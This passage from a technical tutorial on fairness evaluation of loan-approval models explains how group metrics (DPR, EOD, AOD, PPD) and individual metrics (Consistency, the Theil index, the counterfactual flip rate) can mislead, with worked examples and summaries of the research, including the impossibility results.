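EOD alone doesn't show any of this. A model could reach a perfect EOD of zero by refusing loans to group A's repayers until only 60% of them were approved. That would take loans away from 84 creditworthy people without helping anyone in group B. Narrowing a gap by making people worse off without helping the disadvantaged group is called levelling down.

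Whether an update levels down can depend on which rate is used. The TPR rose in B and fell in A, but accuracy fell in both groups, from 74% to 72% in A and from 70% to 67.5% in B. The rise in B's false-positive rate is harder to judge, because thirty more people got loans they wanted but then defaulted.

An evaluator should report each group's own rates next to every gap or ratio. This takes little work. The tutorial *Group Fairness Metrics* shows how to print these rates with Fairlearn's `MetricFrame` tool before calculating the gap or ratio.

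#### Is fairness a zero-sum game?

Methods designed to reduce bias often help one group at another's expense. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eight such methods on five datasets covering income, reoffending, credit, bank marketing and health care. They combined the datasets and their protected attributes with four types of model to create 44 tasks, 32 with one protected attribute and 12 with two. They ran each method 20 times per task on random splits of the data and tested whether each group's rates had changed.

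The table shows how often a rate changed significantly across the 256 combinations of method and single-attribute task. "Privileged" means the group the original models tended to favour.

| Rate | Privileged group: fell | Privileged group: rose | Unprivileged group: fell | Unprivileged group: rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 52% | 7% | 3% | 64% |
| TPR | 51% | 7% | 4% | 55% |
| FPR | 46% | 7% | 3% | 61% |

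Earlier studies of image and language models found levelling down, with no benefit to the worse-off group. Chen and colleagues instead found a pattern they call zero-sum in tabular data. They suggest that large image models fit their training data almost perfectly under fairness constraints but then perform badly on new cases, whereas the constraints had similar effects on training and test data for the tabular models.

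"Zero-sum" is a loose description because one group's gain did not have to equal the other's loss. FairSMOTE, which adds synthetic training cases for underrepresented groups, raised the unprivileged group's TPR by an average of 8.1 points and lowered the privileged group's by 3.5. Another method, which adjusts a model's predictions to equalise error rates, raised the unprivileged group's TPR by 2.5 points and lowered the privileged group's by 4.3. Because these are changes in rates, the number of people affected also depends on the size of each group.

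Chen and colleagues tried to avoid the trade-off by applying MirrorFair, the strongest method, only to the unprivileged group and keeping the original decisions for everyone else. Compared with applying MirrorFair to everyone, this gave the privileged group a higher selection rate in 19 of the 32 single-attribute tasks. The unprivileged group's selection rate was statistically the same in 31 tasks, and accuracy was the same in 28. The overall selection rate rose by 3.3 points, compared with 2.3 when MirrorFair was applied to everyone.

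Most people would consider the second version at least as good, since one group does better and the other does no worse. Yet its gap in selection rates was significantly larger in 16 tasks and smaller in only one, and its AOD was worse in 12. An evaluator who looked only at gaps would choose the first version, which takes more away from the privileged group. A lender might still reject the second version because it requires handling applications differently according to a protected attribute, which the law may not allow, and because its precision was lower in six tasks.

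The evidence applies only indirectly to retraining on feedback, which may not aim to close any gap. It does show that when a gap in a loan model shrinks, someone can easily end up worse off, and that this loss is easy to measure.

### Choices that change the score

#### Ratio or difference

Suppose an update raises one group's approval rate from 40% to 90% and the other's from 20% to 60%. The difference grows from 20 to 30 points, but the ratio improves from 0.50 to 0.67. Both calculations are correct, so the evaluator has to decide before seeing the results whether to report the difference, the ratio, or both.

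A ratio also depends on which outcome the evaluator counts. If a model approves 98% of one group and 96% of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.98, which is close to parity. The ratio of rejection rates, 2% and 4%, is only 0.50, although the difference between the groups is two percentage points for both outcomes.

Taka and colleagues divide the lowest selection rate by the highest, so DPR can't exceed 1. AIF360's disparate impact metric instead divides the unprivileged group's rate by the privileged group's. If an update raised group B's approval rate to 66% and left A's at 60%, disparate impact would be 1.10 and DPR would be 0.91. A higher DPR always means more equal selection rates, but a higher disparate impact does so only up to 1.

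#### Signed or absolute AOD

AOD averages the gaps in TPR and FPR, which can have opposite signs and cancel out. A third model might have a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% for group A, and a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 40% for group B. It makes both kinds of error more often for B, but the gaps, taken as B minus A, are −0.20 for TPR and +0.20 for FPR, so its AOD is zero.

| Way of combining the gaps | Frozen | Updated | Third model |
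|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the signed gaps | −0.20 | −0.025 | 0 |
| Absolute value of that average | 0.20 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Average of the absolute gaps | 0.20 | 0.025 | 0.20 |
| Larger absolute gap | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

In AIF360, `average_odds_difference` is the signed average of the gaps, and `average_abs_odds_difference` is the average of their absolute values. Chen and colleagues take the absolute value only after averaging, so gaps of opposite sign still cancel. In a GitHub discussion, a Fairlearn programmer was "very surprised" that AIF360 would allow this. According to a 2024 entry on AIF360's *Issues* page, the toolkit wrongly presents the signed average as a relaxed form of equalized odds, which requires both TPR and FPR to be equal.

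The signed version of AOD shows whether one group gets more lenient decisions than the other at both levels of creditworthiness. But a value near zero is not evidence of separation, so the average of the absolute gaps is safer.

#### Which groups to compare

With more than two groups, the evaluator must decide which ones go into the formula. The two main toolkits handle this differently:

| | AIF360 | Fairlearn |
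|---|---|---|
| Groups compared | The user names the privileged and unprivileged groups | The groups with the highest and lowest rates |
| Sign of a difference in rates | Unprivileged minus privileged, so it can be negative | Never negative |
| Combining TPR and FPR gaps | Signed average, absolute average or larger gap, depending on the function | Larger gap by default, average on request |

Naming the groups in advance makes the direction of a disparity clear, but it isn't always obvious which group is privileged. *Fair Enough* (Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) lists older people as the privileged group in a standard dataset about bank marketing, but younger people in one about heart disease. An evaluator who used the same setting for both would reverse the sign of the disparity in one of them.

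Fairlearn's approach needs no such decision, but the groups with the highest and lowest rates may change between versions. If applicants under 25 have the lowest approval rate before an update and applicants over 65 have the lowest after it, the gap can stay the same even though a different group is disadvantaged. Fairlearn can also compare each group with the whole population. In the running example, the frozen model approves 74% of all repayers, so the largest difference between a group's TPR and the overall rate is 0.14, compared with 0.20 between the groups.

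Comparing only the best and worst groups ignores the groups in between. Suppose an update changes four groups' approval rates from 70%, 60%, 60% and 50% to 70%, 70%, 50% and 50%. The gap is 20 points both times. *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (Sheng, Zhang and Diao, 2025) proposes using measures that take every group into account, such as the Gini index, which economists use for income inequality. In this example it rises from 0.063 to 0.083. The Gini index is harder to explain to a loan applicant than the gap, though, and it doesn't identify the group that lost out, which a table of all the groups' rates would show.

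Chen and colleagues observed such changes in the middle groups. In the 12 tasks where they used two protected attributes at once, they ranked the four resulting groups from most to least privileged. The least privileged group's selection rate rose significantly in 57 of 84 tests and fell in four. The second most privileged group's rate rose in 23 and fell in 25.

#### Age bands

Age has no natural groups, so the evaluator has to create them. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of applicants in their twenties, thirties, forties, fifties and sixties, and approves 40%, 60%, 70%, 70% and 50% of them. With these five groups, DPR is 0.57. With two groups split at age 40, DPR is 0.79, and younger applicants have the lower approval rate. If the split is at 60, DPR is 0.83, and older applicants have the lower rate.

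Splitting a group into smaller ones can never raise DPR, since at least one part will have a rate no higher than the original group's and another part a rate no lower, so it is risky to compare the DPRs of attributes with different numbers of groups. For the initial model in their first study, Taka and colleagues report a DPR of 0.76 for gender, 0.65 for marital status and 0.46 for age. Some of that difference may be due to how many categories each attribute has.

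#### Intersections

Subgroup fairness needs its own calculation. For example, a model might approve 70% of younger women, 50% of older women, 50% of younger men and 70% of older men, with equal numbers in each group. The approval rate is then 60% for women, men, younger people and older people, so DPR is 1 for both gender and age, but 0.71 across the four combined groups.

Grazioso and colleagues handle this by treating every combination of attributes as its own group, so the number of groups grows quickly. Two genders, five marital statuses and five age bands make 50 groups. With 1,000 applicants, those groups would average 20 people each, which is too few for reliable rates. Grazioso and colleagues cite work by Kearns and others, who look for disparities across a very large number of subgroups but weight each one according to its size. The weighting makes the search less sensitive to noise,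 but also less sensitive to a severe problem in a small group.

### Decisions with more than two outcomes

Many lenders don't just approve or reject. They may offer a standard interest rate, offer a higher one or refuse. To use the ordinary metrics, an evaluator might combine the two kinds of approval:

| Outcome | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rate | 50% | 20% |
| Higher rate | 18% | 48% |
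| Refused | 32% | 32% |

Both groups have an approval rate of 68%, so DPR is a perfect 1. But people in group A are two and a half times as likely to get the standard rate.

Grazioso and colleagues extend the metrics to any number of outcomes and groups. For each outcome, they find the largest gap between any two groups, then report the largest of these gaps, which is 0.30 in the example above. For predictive parity, they require equal precision for every decision, including rejection. This changes the score even when there are only two outcomes. By their definition, the frozen model in the running example has a PPD of 0.10 instead of 0.07, because the precision gap is larger among rejected applicants than among approved ones.

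They also measured what happens when an evaluator reduces several outcomes to two. They trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, on two datasets with three outcomes each. One sorts US adults by income and education, and the other sorts students into those who dropped out, stayed enrolled or graduated. For each outcome in turn, they merged the other two, either before training a new model or only when scoring the existing one. They averaged the results over ten splits of the data.

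The table shows the demographic parity gap between women and men in the first dataset. The figure for all three outcomes together was 0.323.

| Outcome compared with the other two | Merged before training | Merged when scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Low income, less education | 0.024 | 0.049 |
| Low income, more education | 0.345 | 0.323 |
| High income | 0.261 | 0.274 |

An evaluator who looked only at the first row would see almost no disparity. Across all the metrics, merging outcomes usually lowered the score, by as much as 0.40 for predictive parity in the student data, but sometimes raised it. When Grazioso and colleagues trained a model only to distinguish enrolled students from the rest, the accuracy gap between groups defined by gender and international status was 0.40, compared with 0.24 for the three-outcome model. About 18% of students were in the enrolled category, and the two-outcome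 model identified 42% of them.

Grazioso and colleagues conclude that evaluators should always use the multi-outcome versions. However, some of the underestimates result from how they set up the comparison. Their multi-outcome score is the largest gap for any outcome, so a score for one outcome will often be lower. For demographic parity, an evaluator can get exactly the multi-outcome figure from a single test set by scoring each outcome against the rest and taking the largest gap.

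Merging outcomes doesn't work for error rates. If the evaluator merges the higher rate with refusal, a model can wrongly refuse good applicants in group B while wrongly offering those in group A the higher rate, and both mistakes will look the same. To find such a difference, the evaluator has to keep all three outcomes separate and compare each type of mistake between the groups.

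## Calculating individual fairness metrics

Group metrics compare rates, so they can't show whether two applicants with nearly identical files got the same decision. Individual fairness metrics try to measure that, but evaluators have less experience with them. Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025) reviewed 95 studies in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* and found that research concentrates on group fairness. Three individual metrics are simple enough to add to most audits: Consistency, the Theil index and the counterfactual flip rate. Each uses a different idea of what it means to treat people alike.

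### Similar people, similar outcomes

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, wrote the principle that similar people should get similar outcomes as a formula:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are two applicants, and d(x, y) is the distance between them, from 0 for people who should count as the same to 1 for people who are as different as possible. M(x) is the set of probabilities with which the model gives x each outcome, and D measures how far two such sets differ. If the only outcomes are approval and rejection, D can be the difference between the two applicants' approval probabilities. The formula is a Lipschitz condition, which limits how much a function's output can change when its input changes.

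Suppose two applicants are 0.1 apart. A model that approves them with probabilities 0.70 and 0.75 meets the condition, but one that approves them with probabilities 0.70 and 0.85 breaks it, because the difference of 0.15 is greater than 0.1.

However, few lenders decide by lottery. A model with a fixed threshold approves each applicant with probability 0 or 1. The earlier applicants who scored 0.59 and 0.61 fall on either side of the threshold, so their approval probabilities differ by 1. This violates the condition unless the two have nothing relevant in common. An evaluator can instead apply the condition to the scores, which differ by only 0.02, but this doesn't test the decisions that applicants receive.

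Dwork and colleagues point out that a model can always meet the condition by treating everyone the same. They therefore also measure usefulness, and look for the model that serves the lender best among those that meet the condition. An evaluator who checks only the condition can't rule out a useless model.

### Who decides what counts as similar

The formula can't be used until someone supplies the distance d(x, y). A test set of 1,000 applicants contains 499,500 pairs, each of which needs a distance. Dwork and colleagues call the need for this distance "one of the most challenging aspects" of their approach. They want the distance to be public and open to revision, and suggest that a regulator could impose it or a civil rights organisation could propose it.

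The distance is hard to choose because the choice involves most of the judgement about what is fair. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives the example of a company choosing between three job candidates. One has a bachelor's degree and a year of experience, and another has a master's degree and a year of experience. The company has to decide whether the first candidate is closer to the second than to the third, and by how much. Similarly, a lender that treats a nurse and a self-employed builder as similar because they have the same income has decided that self-employment is a poor reason to refuse a loan.

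A lender could use an existing credit score as the distance, but if the model relies heavily on that score, the test is close to circular. Researchers have also tried to learn the distance. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019) describes methods that cluster people by their features, and others that ask a panel of ethical experts to compare pairs of candidates. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) proposes asking experts about only a small sample of pairs. A sample can't guarantee that the condition holds for every pair, but it can support a weaker guarantee.

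An auditor could do something similar by showing a panel a few hundred pairs of applications and asking which pairs deserve the same decision. The auditor would then count, for each model, how many of those pairs received two different decisions. Randomly chosen applications are rarely alike, so most of the pairs should be chosen for their similarity.

### Consistency

Consistency, which Zemel and colleagues introduced in 2013, avoids the need for a panel by calculating similarity from the applicants' features. For each person, the evaluator finds the k nearest neighbours and compares the person's decision with the average decision for those neighbours:

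Consistency = 1 − (1/n) × Σ |ŷᵢ − average ŷ of i's k nearest neighbours|

Here n is the number of people, and ŷ is 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection. Suppose an approved applicant has five neighbours, three of them approved. The neighbours' average is 0.6, so this applicant contributes |1 − 0.6| = 0.4 to the sum. A rejected applicant with the same neighbours would contribute 0.6. If every applicant contributed 0.4, Consistency would be 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The ideal value is 1.

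Evaluators who write their own code should be careful with the formula in Majumder and colleagues' table of toolkit metrics. It subtracts the sum of the neighbours' decisions instead of their average, then divides by the number of neighbours. For the approved applicant above, this happens to give the same answer, |1 − 3| ÷ 5 = 0.4. But if all five neighbours were approved, the contribution should be 0, and the printed formula gives 0.8.

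Majumder and colleagues also list Consistency as a dataset metric, which needs only one set of labels. To test a model, the evaluator must supply the model's decisions as those labels. If the evaluator supplies the recorded outcomes by mistake, the frozen and updated models will get the same score.

#### Why a high score may mean little

A model that approves everyone or refuses everyone has a perfect Consistency of 1, and reversing every decision a model makes leaves its score unchanged. *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (Speicher, Heidari and colleagues, 2018) makes the same objection to the Lipschitz condition, using the example of a model that releases defendants before trial if and only if they will go on to violate the terms of their release.

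Consistency also depends on the approval rate. If a model approved people at random, its expected Consistency would be 0.50 at a 50% approval rate and 0.82 at a 90% rate. An update that only makes the model more lenient can therefore raise the score. Comparing the models at matched approval rates reduces this problem.

The result also depends on the number of neighbours. Suppose an approved applicant's nearest neighbour is approved, as are three of the nearest five and four of the nearest ten. The applicant contributes 0 with one neighbour, 0.4 with five and 0.6 with ten. There is no correct number, so the evaluator should choose one in advance and perhaps report results for a second as a check.

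The neighbours themselves depend on how the evaluator scales the features. Here are three applicants:

| | Income | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | $30,000 | 25 |
| Candidate neighbour P | $30,500 | 60 |
| Candidate neighbour Q | $32,000 | 26 |

If the evaluator measures income in dollars, P is nearer, because its income differs by only $500, compared with $2,000 for Q, and the ages barely affect the distance. If income is in thousands of dollars, Q is nearer, at about 2 units away compared with about 35 for P. Rescaling every feature to the same spread removes the effect of the units, but it also gives every feature equal importance. In a model with 49 features, like the one that Taka and colleagues trained, trivial details can together outweigh income and debt.

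Age is a protected attribute here, and if the evaluator leaves it out, P is nearer regardless of the units. Including protected attributes tends to give people neighbours from their own group, which can hide discrimination. If every applicant's neighbours all share the applicant's gender, a model that approves every man and refuses every woman gets a perfect score. It is usually better to leave protected attributes out, although occupation and other correlated features will still separate the groups to some extent.

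To compare two versions of a model, the evaluator can find each person's neighbours once and use the same neighbours for both. The evaluator should check that the software doesn't count people as their own nearest neighbours, because that would inflate the score.

### The Theil index

Speicher and colleagues avoid having to define a distance between people by treating them as similar if they have the same true label. They give each applicant a benefit, b = ŷ − y + 1, where y is 1 for someone who would repay and 0 for someone who would not. A wrong refusal counts as 0, a correct decision as 1 and a wrong approval as 2. The evaluator then measures how unequal these benefits are, using an index that economists apply to incomes.

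The Theil index is one such measure:

T = (1/n) × Σ (bᵢ/μ) × ln(bᵢ/μ)

In this formula, μ is the average benefit and ln is the natural logarithm. A person with a benefit of 0 adds 0 to the sum. If everyone has the same benefit, the index is 0, its ideal value.

The running example with 1,000 applicants gives these figures:

| | Benefit | Frozen model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 0 | 164 | 165 |
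| Correct decisions | 1 | 724 | 702 |
| Wrong approvals | 2 | 112 | 133 |
| Average benefit | | 0.948 | 0.968 |
| Theil index | | 0.217 | 0.223 |

For the frozen model, a correct decision gives a benefit of 1 ÷ 0.948 = 1.055 times the average and contributes 1.055 × ln 1.055 = 0.0563. A wrong approval gives 2.110 times the average and contributes 1.575. Wrong refusals contribute nothing directly, but they lower the average, which increases the other terms. The index is therefore (724 × 0.0563 + 112 × 1.575) ÷ 1,000 = 0.217. The same calculation for the updated model gives 0.223.

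The update cut the equal opportunity difference (EOD) from 0.20 to 0.05, but the index got slightly worse because the updated model made 22 more errors, 21 of them wrong approvals.

#### Lenient models and the choice of benefits

If the lender approved all 1,000 applicants, 380 of whom would default, the Theil index would be 0.060, far better than for either model. If it refused everyone, the index would be 0.968. With these benefit values, a mixture of ones and twos is less unequal than one that includes zeros.

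Speicher and colleagues saw this in their experiments on income and reoffending data. As they raised the threshold, rejecting more people, unfairness increased steadily for all three standard types of classifier, while accuracy first rose and then fell. They used another index from the same family as the Theil index, equal to half the squared coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average). In the loan example, that index rises from 0.152 to 0.158, so it moves in the same direction as the Theil index.

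The benefit values are also debatable. Someone who gets a loan and defaults may end up worse off than someone who was correctly refused, yet the formula gives the defaulter the highest benefit. Speicher and colleagues acknowledge that the values should depend on the context. If a wrong approval counted as 1, like a correct decision, the Theil index would barely change after retraining, from 0.179 to 0.180. If it counted as 0, like a wrong refusal, the index would rise from 0.323 to 0.354. The evaluator should fix the values before seeing the results, and a lender with good evidence about the harm of default could base them on that evidence.

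#### Inequality within and between groups

Unlike Consistency, the Theil index splits exactly into inequality between groups and inequality within them. The between-group part is the index recalculated with each person's benefit replaced by their group's average. The within-group part is the average of the groups' own Theil indices, weighted by each group's share of the total benefit.

| | Frozen model | Updated model |
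|---|---|---|
| Average benefit in group A | 0.980 | 0.930 |
| Average benefit in group B | 0.900 | 1.025 |
| Theil index within A alone | 0.190 | 0.229 |
| Theil index within B alone | 0.259 | 0.212 |
| Within-group part | 0.2163 | 0.2218 |
| Between-group part | 0.0009 | 0.0011 |

The between-group part makes up about 0.4% of the index before the update and 0.5% after it. Group disparities still matter in this example, since the frozen model approves 80% of A's repayers and only 60% of B's. The share is small because individual benefits range from 0 to 2, while the group averages are close together. Even if the lender approved everyone in A and refused everyone in B, the between-group part would be only 0.088 out of 0.275, or about a third.

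The between-group part can also be zero when error rates differ between groups, because wrong refusals and wrong approvals in the same group cancel out. With these benefit values, a group's average benefit equals its selection rate minus its base rate, plus 1. If a model approved 70% of A and 50% of B, matching their base rates, the between-group part would be zero, even if the model approved 90% of A's repayers and only 60% of B's.

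The index also doesn't show which group has the advantage. Under the frozen model, B's selection rate was ten points below its base rate, and A's was two points below. After the update, B's was 2.5 points above and A's was seven points below. The advantage passed from A to B, but the between-group part of the index barely changed. Inequality fell within B and rose within A, which the overall index doesn't show either.

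Speicher and colleagues found a similarly small share in real data. For a logistic regression model predicting reoffending, overall unfairness reached about 0.6 at the most extreme threshold, while the between-group part never exceeded about 0.01. The share grew when they divided people by more attributes, because splitting groups further can only increase the between-group part. If each person formed a separate group, that part would equal the whole index.

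They also trained versions of the reoffending model with increasingly strict limits on the difference in false-negative rates between white and non-white defendants. The between-group part of overall unfairness fell, but inequality among white defendants rose almost continuously. At some settings, overall unfairness was higher than without a limit.

### The counterfactual flip rate

The counterfactual flip rate is the share of applicants whose decision changes when the evaluator switches only their protected attribute and runs the model again. If switching the recorded gender changes 30 of 1,000 decisions, the flip rate is 3%. Benítez-Peña and colleagues treat this kind of test as a special case of the Lipschitz condition, in which the two similar people are an applicant and a copy of that applicant with the protected attribute switched.

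The calculation requires access to both models, not just a table of their past decisions. It doesn't require true labels or a general measure of distance. If an attribute has more than two values, the evaluator must decide which other values to try for each applicant. With marital status, for example, the evaluator could count an applicant if any other status would change the decision.

The evaluator should also report the direction of the changes. If 27 of the 30 applicants would do better as men, the model favours men, but if 15 would do better as men and 15 as women, it uses gender inconsistently. The average change in score is also useful because changing gender can shift every applicant's score but flip only the decisions close to the threshold.

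The main weakness of the flip rate is that it is always zero for a model that doesn't use the protected attribute, even if the model is unfair. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) explains that other features, such as postcodes, can be highly correlated with ethnicity.

#### How it differs from causal counterfactual fairness

Unlike the flip rate, a causal test accounts for how the protected attribute may have affected the rest of the application. Suppose a lender's model doesn't use gender but penalises gaps in employment, and it refuses a woman who took two years off to care for her children. Changing her recorded gender doesn't change the decision, so she adds nothing to the flip rate. But if she had been a man, she might well have had no gap and got the loan.

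To run the causal test, the evaluator needs a causal model of how gender affects employment, income and everything else on the form, and must decide which of these effects are unfair. The data alone are rarely enough to do either, and the test can give different results for the same applicant under two reasonable causal models.

Changing one attribute can also create people who couldn't exist. If the evaluator changes a 60-year-old's age to 25 but leaves 35 years of employment on the form, the application is unlike any in the model's training data, so a changed decision is weak evidence of discrimination. The evaluator can exclude impossible combinations, using the same rule for the original and retrained models.

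A flip rate is still a good way to detect direct use of a protected attribute, and a rise after an update deserves an explanation. A drop in the rate is less informative if the developer retrained the model on copies of applications with the attribute switched, because that trains the model to pass this test.

### Can one kind of metric stand in for the other?

Good results on group metrics don't guarantee good results for individuals, or the reverse, so even an evaluator with limited time needs to measure both. Dwork and colleagues give the example of firms that, under audit, interview enough minority candidates but take less care to invite the strongest ones. The groups have equal interview rates, but well-qualified minority candidates lose their chance.

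"Fairness Through Awareness" proves that when a model meets the Lipschitz condition, the largest possible gap between two groups' approval rates equals the earthmover distance between the groups. This is the smallest average distance that members of one group would have to "move" for its mix of applicants to match the other's.

In the income-band example used earlier for conditional demographic disparity, 86% of applicants in group A are in the higher band, compared with 30% in group B. Suppose the distance between two people is 0 if they are in the same band and 0.5 if they are not. To make the groups match, 56% of one group would have to move by 0.5, so the earthmover distance is 0.28. The frozen model approves 75% of the higher band and 25% of the lower. If these are the approval probabilities for every person in each band, the model just meets the Lipschitz condition, and the 28-point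 gap between the groups' approval rates is the largest the condition allows. If the bands were 0.1 apart, the largest allowed gap would be 5.6 points.

Individual fairness therefore brings equal approval rates only if the groups are similar under the chosen distance. Dwork and colleagues describe how an advertiser could exploit this. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of the population, and 90% of its members have low credit scores, as do an equal number of people in the majority. The advertiser could show an off-putting advertisement to everyone with a low score, which would drive away 90% of the minority and only 10% of the majority while still treating people with similar scores alike.

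#### Rank correlations in recommender systems

In *Stairway to Fairness*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) tested whether group and individual fairness metrics agree in practice. They used three datasets, covering film, job and music recommendations, with 620, 523 and 16,611 test users. Four language models made the recommendations, each with one prompt that included protected attributes and one that didn't, which gave eight systems to rank for each dataset.

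The researchers scored how well the top ten recommendations suited each user. They then calculated how unequal these scores were between groups and between individuals, and ranked the eight systems by each metric. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. They treated two metrics as equivalent only if tau was at least 0.9.

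No individual metric consistently reached that level with any group metric. The group metric that came closest was the coefficient of variation, whose correlation with an individual metric ranged from 0.64 to 0.79. Eight systems form 28 pairs, so without ties a correlation of 0.79 means that the two metrics rank three pairs in opposite orders, and 0.64 means five pairs. The standard deviation, used as a measure of individual unfairness, often ranked the systems in roughly the opposite order to the group metrics.

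There was more agreement about which system was fairest. When Rampisela and colleagues used the Gini index for both groups and individuals, the same system ranked first at both levels in all three datasets. They suggest that the individual version can help identify the fairest system when the protected attributes are missing. That may be useful for choosing among several systems, but it is risky when comparing just two versions of a model, because any disagreement between the group and individual rankings would reverse the conclusion.

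Inequality between groups and inequality between individuals also differed greatly. For the system with the best film recommendations, the Gini index was 0.13 between groups and 0.71 between individuals. Inequality within groups was nearly as high as inequality between all individuals, no matter how the researchers grouped the users.

These results apply more directly to the Theil index than to Consistency, because the study's individual metrics measure whether everyone gets equally good recommendations, regardless of which users are similar. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Rampisela, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes this study, also develops a metric that accounts for user similarity. Rampisela warns that researchers often adopt fairness metrics without knowing which outputs produce the best and worst scores. An evaluator of a loan model can check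 this quickly by scoring models that approve everyone, refuse everyone or predict perfectly.

### Is the conflict between individual and group fairness real?

The review by Benítez-Peña and colleagues covers 16 works that address both group and individual fairness, and it formalizes the earlier example in which separate thresholds led to different decisions for two nearly identical applicants. If a model's scores differ between groups, any adjustment that makes the scores independent of group membership has to treat the groups differently. Two people who differ only in the protected attribute can then get different results even though the distance between them is 0, which breaks the Lipschitz condition.

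Binns argues that such conflicts come from unstated assumptions about the causes of a disparity, and that the underlying principles are compatible. In his example, a college concludes that discrimination and other disadvantages lowered one group's admissions test scores by an average of 100 points. The college could use a group metric, such as equal admission rates, or keep an individual metric and change the distance so that an applicant from that group with 1,500 points counts as similar to one from the other group with 1,600. Both choices are based on the same view of what applicants deserve.

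Binns also questions whether individual fairness treats people as individuals. A model gives the same result to everyone with the same recorded features, even if they differ in other ways. In that sense, he considers individual fairness a form of group fairness with very small groups.

His argument weakens the formal proof, which assumes that two people with the same features are equally deserving. Dwork and colleagues had already allowed that such people might not be, noting that some colleges add points to disadvantaged students' test scores. They suggest adjusting the distance between groups until the Lipschitz condition leads to equal rates.

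Benítez-Peña and colleagues take the opposite view from Binns, though they don't answer Binns point by point. They argue that the incompatibility reflects "deeper normative tensions" about which kind of fairness should come first. They also discuss a dissenting proposal, accurate fairness, which ties the treatment of similar individuals to the true labels. On that view, some of the apparent trade-offs come from biased data.

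Binns is persuasive about the principles, but his solution requires a number that may be very hard to justify. If disadvantage lowers a group's scores by 100 points on average, the effect on individual members may range from nothing to far more than 100 points, so a uniform adjustment will still misjudge individuals. A lender may also lack the legal power to adjust for a protected attribute, and a borrower whose low income results from discrimination still has to repay the loan.

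Once the evaluator has fixed the distance, the conflict between group and individual fairness is real for the models being compared. If an update narrows the gap in approval rates but lowers Consistency, the evaluator can look at the pairs of neighbours who received the same decision before the update and different decisions after it. If most of these pairs involve applicants from different groups, the lender has to decide whether their files really are equivalent. If most involve applicants from the same group, an adjustment for group disadvantage can't explain the different decisions, and the update has probably made the model more arbitrary.

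## Why metrics conflict and how to choose a set

In the example with 1,000 applicants, the update improved the demographic parity ratio (DPR), the equal opportunity difference (EOD) and the average odds difference (AOD), but more than doubled the predictive parity difference (PPD). Some such conflicts follow from arithmetic, so retraining cannot remove them, while others come from the particular model, and a better one might avoid them. Metrics can also agree simply because they measure nearly the same thing.

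### The equation behind the conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that one equation links a group's base rate, true-positive rate (TPR), false-positive rate (FPR) and precision. To derive it, take a group of n applicants with base rate p. The model approves n × p × TPR repayers and n × (1 − p) × FPR defaulters. Dividing the second number by the first gives the number of approved defaulters per approved repayer, which also equals (1 − precision) ÷ precision. Setting the two expressions equal and rearranging gives:

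FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × TPR

The equation is easier to use in another form. The number of approved repayers per approved defaulter equals p/(1 − p) multiplied by TPR/FPR:

| | p/(1 − p) | TPR/FPR | Approved repayers per approved defaulter | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, frozen | 2.33 | 2.00 | 4.67 | 82.4% |
| B, frozen | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 75.0% |
| A, updated | 2.33 | 2.14 | 5.00 | 83.3% |
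| B, updated | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 66.7% |

In group A, 70% of members would repay, compared with 50% in group B, so the groups would have equal precision only if B's TPR/FPR were 2.33 times A's. Under the frozen model it was 1.5 times A's, which offset part of the difference in base rates. The update gave both groups an FPR of 35% and similar TPRs, so their ratios became close and the precision gap widened.

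Two groups can have equal FPRs and equal precision. With an FPR of 35% in both groups, approving only 30% of A's repayers would lower A's precision to B's 67%, but EOD would be 0.40. Raising B's precision to A's level instead would require a TPR of 175%, which is impossible.

Chouldechova used the equation to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Because these base rates differ, an imperfect tool that satisfies Northpointe's criterion must have unequal error rates, so both findings could be correct.

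### What the impossibility results rule out

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They set three conditions:

- Scores mean the same in each group. Of the people who score 0.7, for example, 70% turn out positive.
- People who turn out positive have the same average score in each group.
- People who turn out negative have the same average score in each group.

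A scoring method can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. This applies whether the scores come from a loan officer or an algorithm. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a method can come very close to meeting all three only if its predictions are close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal.

*On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) reports that when base rates differ, keeping the first condition, known as calibration, while equalising just one error rate necessarily increases the disparity in the other (tested on income predictions, among others). A lender that keeps its scores calibrated and narrows only the gap in wrongful refusals should therefore expect a larger gap in wrongful approvals.

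Equal selection rates and equal error rates also conflict. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is its base rate. If both groups had a TPR of 75% and an FPR of 35%, the model would approve 63% of A and 55% of B. This eight-point gap is the difference in base rates (0.20) multiplied by the difference between TPR and FPR (0.40). It disappears only if the model approves repayers and defaulters equally often, which is why *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) concludes that meeting both criteria amounts to random selection.

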